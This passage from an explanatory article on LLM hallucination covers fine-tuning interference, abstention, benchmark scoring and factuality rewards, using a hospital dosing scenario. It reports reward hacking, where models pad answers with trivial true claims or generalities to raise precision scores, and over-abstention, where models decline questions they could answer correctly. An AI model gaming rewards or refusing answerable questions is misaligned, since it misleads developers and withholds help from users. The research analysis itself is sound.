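The case against a habit of answering is weaker. Training on unfamiliar names could teach a model to guess about them even if training on strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" does not, because such strings are easy to tell apart from names. Another result from Gekhman and colleagues fits the habit explanation better. Learning Unknown facts also lowered their models' accuracy on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For example, training on where one thing is located made the model worse at saying who founded another. The effect was weaker than on the trained kinds of question, with a slope of −3.0 compared with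 −8.3. Both mechanisms may well contribute, with interference causing most of the errors on questions close to the new facts.

### A simple model of interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a single table of numbers W that links subjects to answers. Each subject x has a key k(x), the list of numbers that represents its name inside the model. Each answer y has a direction u(y). Storing a fact adds the product of the two to the table, and looking one up gives every possible answer a score:

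W = sum of u(answer) · k(subject)ᵀ over all stored facts

score of y for x = u(y)ᵀ · W · k(x)

The model gives the answer with the highest score. For Milan that is Italy, as long as Italy stays ahead of every other country.

Now train the model on "Bergadena is in Greece". One training step changes the table by

η · ( u(Greece) − ū ) · k(Bergadena)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The training example doesn't mention Milan, but Milan's scores come from the same table. Multiplying the change by k(Milan) shows what happens to them:

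shift in a score for Milan = push × overlap

The push depends on the answers and the learning rate. The overlap is k(Bergadena) · k(Milan), which is large when the model represents the two names similarly.

Suppose the new fact has a push of 2 in favour of Greece over Italy, and Italy leads by 1 when the question is about Milan. If the overlap is 0.7, Greece gains 1.4 and overtakes Italy, so the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new place has a random identifier, the model learns the new fact equally well, but the overlap is only 0.05, so Greece gains 0.1 and the answer is still Italy.

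When a model learns many new facts, their pushes towards different countries partly cancel out. The remaining push grows with the number of new facts and their overlap with the old fact, and it overturns facts with a small margin first. This would explain why the models lost more of their MaybeKnown facts. It may also explain why self-distillation works better than a penalty on the weights. The interference changes the scores of rival answers, which self-distillation constrains directly, whereas a weight penalty limits the size of a change regardless of which old facts it affects. A further experiment supports this explanation. Applying the distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to all tokens, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

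The account is only a sketch. It assumes that the keys stay fixed, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the internal representations of held-out places moved about twice as far during training on name-like labels as on identifiers. The measured similarities also don't fit the formula well. In the full derivation, accumulated interference depends on the number of new facts times the average squared overlap. If the similarities in the table are used as the overlaps, this product is about 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like labels, so the identifiers should do more harm. But the name-like labels caused the larger drop, 10.3 points against about 4. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to everything the model reads and causes no interference.

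### Wording, attention and the order of training

The wording around a name matters as well. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught the model the details of 2,000 of them through continued pretraining and kept the other 1,000 as new knowledge for SFT.

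When all the SFT examples about one attribute, such as universities, were about new people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it already knew. Its accuracy on other attributes fell less. The harm was much smaller when some examples about the same attribute were about familiar people. A small set of only new facts did more damage than a larger set that mixed new and known facts. For the hospital, this suggests that a training set about new drugs should also include the same kinds of questions about drugs the model already knows.

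The order of the training data also matters. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts followed by a small number of known ones, a method they call KnownPatch. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts. It did worse when the same data was shuffled.

They link the damage to attention. After learning new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the words around it, so it was more likely to give an answer that was typical for the question rather than true of the person. Training on known facts had the opposite effect. The link is imperfect, however, because when they added a penalty to keep the attention layers' outputs stable, the model hallucinated less on Wikidata questions even though its attention to the names in them fell further.

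Dang and colleagues trained the model on new facts in one reasoning task, then tested it on rewritten versions of that task to see how errors spread.

| Wording of the test task | Meaning | Shared tokens | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

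Errors spread to tasks with similar wording, almost regardless of meaning. This complicates the interference account, which Kaplan and colleagues describe in terms of semantic overlap. The name-like labels in their experiment also share pieces of spelling with real names, so the experiment can't separate the effects of similar meaning from those of similar text.

### New facts that the model only seems to learn

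The hospital might accept some forgetting if its model reliably learned the new doses, but it has reason to check whether the model did. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* describes a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but those questions closely resembled the training questions.

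A harder check put 39 function names from the library through four tests, dropping each name at its first failure. The model could describe 20 of the 23 functions whose names showed their purpose, such as "add_data", but only 3 of the 16 whose names did not. Given a description of the task, it could then name the right function for 9 of those it had described. When the question listed similar invented names as alternatives, it chose only one of the 9 correctly. That function failed the last test, which asked about its similarity to a function on another platform. The model had apparently been guessing from the names. This is weak evidence about current models, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the training set was tiny. The same check would suit drug names, though, because many end in a syllable that indicates the type of drug.

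### Wrong answers that are not lost facts

Kaplan and colleagues' definition of hallucination leaves out false statements about things the model never knew, which are probably most of the hallucinations users encounter. It can also include cases where the model fails a question it used to get right but states nothing false.

In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. They examined 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. On 77.3% of them, the fine-tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong format for the automatic marking. With four worked examples added to the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Kaplan and colleagues' definition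 would count all 300 failures as hallucinations, even though most were problems with length or format.

The same objection is weaker against Kaplan and colleagues' own results. Their training taught the model the exact answer format of the test, and a model that learned the same format from known facts alone lost almost nothing. It is less clear whether the old facts were gone from the weights or just harder to retrieve. None of the models in their study reasons before answering, and a model that does might recover some of those facts.

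A model can keep its old facts and still lose general ability. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three models with 3 to 4 billion weights new facts from recent biomedical articles and engineering documents. Scores on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, reasoning and coding fell by 35 points on average, largely because the models had started to answer everything as briefly as the training examples. Across those tests and a multiple-choice one, a KL penalty on the new answers, similar to self-distillation but with a smaller weight, reduced the average drop only from 28.1 points to 20.6. Applying the penalty to the original model's own answers to general instructions reduced the drop to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts just as well. A hospital that trains a model on short answers about doses would therefore need to apply the penalty to general examples.

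### Longer answers

Most of these experiments use answers of a few words, but a doctor may ask for a paragraph. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied filtering to longer answers. They split each training answer into claims, asked the base model five questions about each claim and sampled two replies to every question. If the base model could not recall a claim consistently, another model rewrote the training answer without it. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge remained.

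Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 3,468 examples, with either the original answers or rewritten ones, and then asked for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims after training on the original answers and 56.2% after training on the rewritten ones. Training on answers written by the base model did not help, presumably because they contained its errors.

Judging from the reported percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. Much of the change came from biographies the model no longer attempted. It declined 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 after ordinary training, and nearly all of those refusals were for people the ordinary model had made false claims about.

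## Declining to answer

Becker and colleagues' model made far fewer false claims largely because it declined half of the biography requests. Declining to answer, usually by saying "I don't know", is called abstention. A hospital can use abstention to reduce the number of doses its model invents, but it needs to know how many correct doses it would lose.

Abstaining is different from not knowing, because a model can state a drug dose it doesn't know, or decline to give one that is stored correctly in its weights. Refusal on safety grounds is different again, since a model that won't explain how to forge a prescription may be able to. A hedged reply gives an answer with a warning, such as "probably 15 mg per kilogram, but check with a pharmacist", and a checker can still mark the dose right or wrong. The line between hedging and abstaining is partly a convention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson,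 Keating and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know, even if it then suggests two names and one is correct.

Researchers can make a model decline more often by adding a "direction", a pattern of internal activity, to its processing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, and finds that they partly overlap. Training a model to admit ignorance might therefore also change how it handles harmful requests, though the study tested only questions built from its own templates.

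A model that always replies "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of zero, but it is useless. A hallucination rate therefore needs to be reported with coverage, the share of questions the model attempts, which is also zero for this model.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so often guess instead of declining to answer. Some facts in the pretraining text follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions. The same may be true of doses of rarely used drugs, because a model can't reliably derive them from the doses of other drugs.

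Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when unsure.

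Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including MMLU-Pro and IFEval, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to pick the version that guesses. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

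The calculation is simple and correct. The claim that scoring affects how models behave is less certain, because it rests on an argument about incentives and not on an experiment in which new grading alone makes models hallucinate less. Grading also can't fully explain hallucination, because in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, learning new facts damaged a model's knowledge of old ones even though no benchmark had rewarded it for guessing about them.

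Users sometimes want a guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, contrasts factual questions with work such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can check code by running it, but a nurse shouldn't check a dose by giving it to a patient. This weakens the case for Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise wrong answers on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs.

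They acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" has limits. It treats a harmless slip the same as recommending a lethal dose, and it ignores any uncertainty an answer expresses. It also marks a long answer wrong whether it contains one false claim or ten.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to set a matching penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

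p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p − pt > t − pt

p > t

Answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. At t = 0 there is no penalty for a wrong answer, as in an ordinary test. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2 by mistake) and 9 points at t = 0.9. If the model is 80% sure of a dose, it should answer at t = 0.75, where the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but decline at t = 0.9, where the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

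Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold t. When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, making it harsher favours models that decline more often, so the ranking doesn't show which model better judges what it knows. With t stated, evaluators can give one model the same questions at several thresholds and check whether it answers more selectively as t rises. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to match the penalty to real harm, which varies with the user and the task. A hospital could do this more easily, for example by requiring 99% confidence for doses and much less for visiting hours.

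The scheme works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 99% sure of a wrong dose will state it at any of these thresholds. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, an older general model. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. Specialised models often go through further reinforcement learning, so the hospital would have to check again that its model's confidence matches its accuracy.

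### One hundred questions, several measures

Suppose the hospital asks its model 100 questions about drugs, then trains it to decline when unsure and asks them again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 60% | 15% |
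| Accuracy on attempted questions | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 23% |
| Score at t = 0.5 (1 point off per wrong answer) | −20 | 20 |
| Score at t = 0.9 (9 points off per wrong answer) | −500 | −100 |

An ordinary test would show accuracy falling from 40% to 35%. A developer who reports accuracy only on attempted questions could announce a rise from 40% to 70%, although users get five fewer right answers per 100 questions.

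If the answers the model still gives are unchanged, it used to answer 5 of the 50 declined questions correctly and 45 incorrectly. Declining them seems to be a good exchange for a hospital, but at t = 0.9 the trained model still scores −100, which is worse than the 0 for a model that never answers. Only 70% of its attempted answers are right, so it is worth using only where the required confidence is below 70%.

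The 23% figure can rise even when the model only improves. If the model later learned to answer 10 of the declined questions correctly, it would have 45 right, 15 wrong and 40 declined. Wrong answers would then be 15 of the 55 questions not answered correctly, or 27%. The increase would come from the change in the denominator, as can happen with rates per claim.

#### The forced-answer test

The table can't show whether the model could still produce the five answers it no longer gives. The hospital can check this with a forced-answer test, which requires a best guess on every question. A score near 40 would mean that the model has kept the knowledge and only abstains more often. A clearly lower score, such as 25, would mean that the knowledge is gone or harder to retrieve.

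With only 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by five points, so a real test needs many more. The base model should take the same test under the same conditions, because lucky guesses raise both models' scores. A model that strongly tends to abstain may also keep replying "I don't know" despite the instruction. Unless the hospital counts those replies separately, it will mistake abstentions for lost knowledge again.

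General tests need a forced-answer version too, because a model that has learned to decline questions about doses may start declining questions about history.

### Teaching a model to decline

An early method, *R-Tuning* (2023), builds its training data by asking the model the training questions and comparing its answers with the correct ones. The main version keeps the correct answers and adds a statement of whether the model is sure. Another version replaces the correct answer with one such as "I do not know the answer" wherever the model was wrong. The study used general LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion weights, which have long been superseded. On unanswerable questions, the models trained with replaced answers declined extremely often, while the original models and those with ordinary fine-tuning seldom did.

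That result alone doesn't show good judgement, because a model that always says "I don't know" would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions. The risk is over-abstention, where a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. To measure this, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, then checks whether the tuned model still answers the ones the original got right and declines the others.

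In the hospital's example, 40 questions were known and 60 unknown. These are two ways the tuned model could reach the same totals of 35 right, 15 wrong and 50 declined.

| | Good judgement | Poorer judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions: right | 35 | 30 |
| Known questions: declined | 5 | 10 |
| Unknown questions: right | 0 | 5 |
| Unknown questions: wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Unknown questions: declined | 45 | 40 |

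Over-abstention, the share of known questions that a model declines to answer, is 12.5% in one case and 25% in the other. The tuned model's five correct answers to unknown questions could be lucky guesses.

Crude labels are a likely cause of over-abstention. If the developer asks only once about a dose that Gekhman and colleagues would class as MaybeKnown, and the model happens to get it wrong, training will teach the model to decline a question it could often answer. Asking several times, with different wording, would give better labels but take more compute.

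### From one field to another

If the hospital trains a model to admit ignorance about drugs, the model may not do the same about law. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights learned to abstain on questions about facts that change over time, and then answered other kinds of questions. Fine-tuning brought some improvement in correct abstentions on the new questions, but the paper concludes that the ability is hard to transfer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier research with the same finding. It also cites a finding that fine-tuning can erode a model's existing ability to abstain, which should worry the hospital more. This may have happened to the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B, which was much worse than its base model at recognising that a patient's records lacked the answer.

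A counterexample is *Abstain-R1* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning on a general model with 3 billion weights. Abstention improved in most of the eight test fields, while accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same or rose slightly. The model abstained sensibly on questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that its training probably barely covered. It became more conservative in safety-sensitive fields, so a hospital using this method should watch for refusals to answer questions the model could have answered.

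*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that abstention can transfer from one kind of prompt to others. The researchers derived an abstention direction from question-answering tests and added it to models' internal activity on other kinds of prompt, without further training. The models then abstained on 88–98% of subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about recent facts, up from 0–44%. In ordinary conversation, where there was no reason to abstain, the rate rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model replied that there was no prior conversation or context.

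A general tendency to withhold answers seems to spread more easily than the judgement about when to withhold them. This evidence is only suggestive, because adding a direction differs from training, and none of these studies compares a medical or legal model with its base model. Still, it is a good reason to check for over-abstention in small talk and arithmetic as well as in pharmacology.

### AA-Omniscience

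AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of knowledge and hallucination, scores abstention across several fields at once. It asks short factual questions about business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of replies in those four groups, Jackson and colleagues define

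net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it corresponds to t = 0.5, although the prompt doesn't include that threshold. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. The 23% in the hospital's example is the same kind of rate.

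These are results from the first version, in November 2025. Figures marked "about" follow from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 81 | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | about 49 | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | about −6 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy but differed widely in how often they guessed wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of the 36 models tested, and a model that never answered would have ranked fourth.

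Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out many that had become too easy. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models score on average about 2 points lower on the new one, so easier questions don't explain the rise. In the November 2026 results on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%.

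The ranking by hallucination rate is quite different. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that, out of every 100 questions, it fails to answer 21 correctly and gets about 12 of those wrong, a hallucination rate of about 57%.

A low rate can come from good judgement or from rarely answering. LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards and probably declines most questions. Artificial Analysis at one point listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate on the older version, at 1%. Gemini 4 Carbon is different because it also ranked first on the benchmark overall when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

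The best model for the hospital therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score about −29. Gemini 4 Carbon gets at most about 4% of all questions wrong, so it would score higher even if it answered only a fifth of all questions correctly. This assumes that the harsher penalty would not change how either model behaves, but Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

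The benchmark also counts towards the company's Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, which is partly what Kalai and colleagues proposed. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate another 5%, according to Artificial Analysis. An improvement shouldn't lower a model's score, but with this combination it can at the top of the ranking. If Fable 5.2 gave right answers to 1% of the benchmark's questions, all of which it had previously declined, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, which would take away 0.14 points and leave it with a tiny net loss.

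Rankings also differ by field. In the first version, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in the science group and sixteenth overall. Small gaps within a field may reflect the choice of questions. GPT-5 generated and filtered the questions, which could favour related models.

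These results compare general models with one another, so they don't show how specialisation affects abstention. The hospital could run its specialised model and the base model on the public questions, but Jackson and colleagues warn that the 600 they released are too few for reliable results in a single field. The hospital would have to write a larger set of its own to compare the two models on pharmacology.

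## Training rewards that penalise false statements

Training on examples of "I don't know" teaches a model to decline questions, but it helps less when only one claim in a long answer is false. Reinforcement learning can target such claims by using a verifier that checks the model's answers for false statements.

Training raises the reward in whatever way is easiest, even if the developer did not intend it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a feverish child of 18 kg, and the reward is the share of claims that are true. An answer with ten claims, one of them false, scores 0.9. The single sentence "Paracetamol can lower a fever" scores 1, and so does "The right dose depends on the child". Padding the answer with trivial true claims would also raise the score, but none of these changes would help the doctor.

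### What happens with a graded reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran into these problems in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta. They scored its answers with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims, as FActScore does, but checks them with a web search. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were hard to find, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

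Their final reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

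| Reward | Supported claims (% of claims) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
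| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model trained for precision and detail has the worst win rate in the table, though a developer who looked only at claims would probably choose it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it filled its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term to the reward largely solved the problem.

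Rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although one might expect it to fall. The "+ 1" in the first term, which prevents division by zero, may be part of the reason. With it, one true claim on its own scores only 1/2, while ten score 10/11, so even an answer with no false claims scores higher if it adds another true one.

The relevance term would be a poor safeguard by itself, because judges don't reliably prefer accurate answers. In the same study, the judge preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B to the older Qwen2.5-32B in 68% of comparisons, although only 38.3% of QwQ-32B's claims were supported, compared with 51.4% of Qwen2.5-32B's.

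### Choosing truthful answers in advance

Developers can also score a batch of answers once, before training, and then train on them with SFT or DPO. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each question. For SFT, they kept the answer with the highest precision. For DPO, they paired a higher-precision answer with a lower-precision one of nearly the same length, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write shorter answers.

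SFT raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 55.9%, but cut their number from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Adding DPO raised the share to 67.8%, about the same as with reinforcement learning, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. Reinforcement learning had a win rate of 54.4%, but part of its advantage comes from the relevance term in its reward, which had no counterpart in the choice of DPO pairs. A fairer comparison is with reinforcement learning that rewarded precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%, about 6 points above DPO.

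In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) improved the training answers before supervised fine-tuning. They checked each step of a model's reasoning and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften whatever depended on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learned to produce both the labels and the more cautious answers. For the general model Qwen3-8B, the share of supported claims rose from 60.2% to 70.8%. The full method, which for smaller models adds a round of distillation from a larger one, also made this model's answers 63% shorter.

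#### PKUE and short factual questions

*Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PKUE, a method that avoids long answers by applying DPO to short questions with one known answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Memory Alignment* (2025), describes the steps. The model answers each question several times, with the randomness turned up so that the answers vary. A verifier compares each answer with the known one, and DPO trains the model on pairs of right and wrong answers. Short answers leave little room for padding and do not need to be split into claims.

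If the model answers a question correctly in two out of eight attempts, there are 2 × 6 = 12 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, but there are none if it is wrong every time. PKUE therefore skips the facts that Gekhman and colleagues would call Unknown, which do the most damage to older knowledge, and trains on facts the model sometimes gets right. It could make the hospital's model more consistent about familiar doses, but it couldn't teach it new ones. PKUE also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which encourages the model to attempt more questions.

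The training questions come from FactualBench, a set of 181,000 questions in Chinese that GPT-4 wrote from popular encyclopedia entries. They cover 21 subjects, including medicine and law. Zhang and colleagues tested PKUE on general models from the Qwen and Baichuan families and report gains on all seven benchmarks, which cover factual accuracy, helpfulness and broader skills. Methods that trained on open-ended questions, such as requests for biographies, lowered scores on some of these benchmarks. The results are encouraging for retaining general ability, but it is not yet known whether a model already specialised in medicine would benefit in the same way.

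### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues use a method they call binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer scores 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web passages, and 0 otherwise. An answer with one wrong date therefore scores 0, the same as a page of fabrications. "I don't know" scores 1 because it contradicts nothing in the passages.

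The team collected up to ten web pages for each training question in advance. During training, a keyword search selects the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, processes these passages and the whole answer together. Computing the reward this way is two to four times faster than with VeriScore and avoids the errors that come from splitting text into claims.

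The verifier checks only whether the retrieved passages contradict a statement. True statements that the passages don't mention are therefore not penalised, but neither are some fabricated ones. A made-up dose for a rare drug would earn the full reward if none of the eight passages gave the real dose.

#### The role of the KL penalty

A model could earn the maximum reward by answering every question with "I don't know". The KL penalty is what discourages this. For an objective of the form "average reward − β · KL", the ideal solution is

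new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

With an all-or-nothing reward, every acceptable answer gets the same multiplier, so the acceptable answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the original model. The table shows what would happen to the answers to two questions about doses if β were 0.2, which makes the multiplier about 148. The real values of β are much smaller.

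| Answer | Half-known dose, before | Half-known dose, after | Barely known dose, before | Barely known dose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 30% | 85% | 1% | 15% |
| "I don't know" | 5% | 14% | 5% | 75% |
| Wrong dose | 65% | 1% | 94% | 10% |

The model mostly answers the first question and mostly declines the second, although nobody labelled either one as known or unknown.

With a graded reward, by contrast, the multipliers for an answer that is 95% true and one that is 90% true differ by a factor of e^(0.05/β). The team used a β of 0.001 for their larger model, which makes this factor e^50. In the ideal solution, such a small difference in score, which may be only an error by the checker, would outweigh everything the original model had learned about which answer is more useful. Real training stops long before this point, but it pushes the model in that direction.

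The all-or-nothing reward still favours short answers to some extent. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 40 claims only 13%. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this effect when they varied β. At 0.001 the model gave brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell, while at 0.003 it kept its level of detail. They probably made this comparison with the 4-billion-weight model, since their main results use 0.003 for that model and 0.001 for the 8-billion-weight one. A hospital would have to find the right value for its own model.

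#### Hallucination and general ability

The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, both general reasoning models, and tested them on four measures of hallucination and ten of ability. Two of the hallucination tests ask for long descriptions of people and other subjects, many of them obscure. The other two are PopQA, which has short factual questions, and GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. The hallucination rate is a share of claims for long answers and a share of questions for short ones.

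The ability tests cover instruction-following and chat (AlpacaEval, ArenaHard and IFEval), reasoning and mathematics (BBH, GSM8K and Minerva) and coding (HumanEval and MBPP). The remaining two tests are PopQA and GPQA again, but this time the model has to answer every question. The results below are for the 8-billion-weight model.

| Training | Long-form hallucination (%) | Short-form hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
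|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT on truthful answers | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on truthful answers | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward from a general judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

SFT had little effect. It trained the model on the most truthful of eight answers to each question, but when most of a model's claims are false, even the best of eight is likely to contain many errors. Using a general judge's scores for overall quality as the reward made long answers less truthful.

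VeriScore reduced long-form hallucination almost as much as the all-or-nothing reward did, but it lowered chat quality much more. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which both rely on a judge model's preferences, account for about four fifths of the fall in the VeriScore model's average score. Its mathematics and coding scores hardly changed. The damage was therefore mostly to open-ended answers, where a graded reward is easiest to hack. The model tended to write in generalities or add true statements that nobody had asked for. The version of VeriScore compared here lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found very important, so the comparison does not test their full reward.

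The rise in average ability from 61.6 to 62.2 is too small to count as an improvement. It depends heavily on a 4-point gain on BBH, while scores on all three tests of instruction-following and chat fell slightly, including a 2-point drop on IFEval. For the smaller model, the all-or-nothing reward cut long-form hallucination from 66.2% to 37.7% and short-form hallucination from 68.7% to 41.9%, and average ability slipped from 58.7 to 58.2. General ability seems to have changed little, with the reservation that the team stopped training whenever a version lost more than 10% on any ability test.

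#### What the model left out

On biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. This is much better than shortening answers indiscriminately, which would have removed correct and incorrect claims in equal proportion. On AlpacaEval, answers also became shorter, yet the judge's raw preference for them stayed at about 59%.

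For short questions, the published figures are enough to work out what happened to right, wrong and declined answers.

| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (% of questions) | about 20 | about 18 | about 49 | about 44 |
| Wrong (% of questions) | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Declined (% of questions) | about 8 | 55.2 | about 1 | 27.5 |
| Right with a forced answer (% of questions) | 20.2 | 20.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

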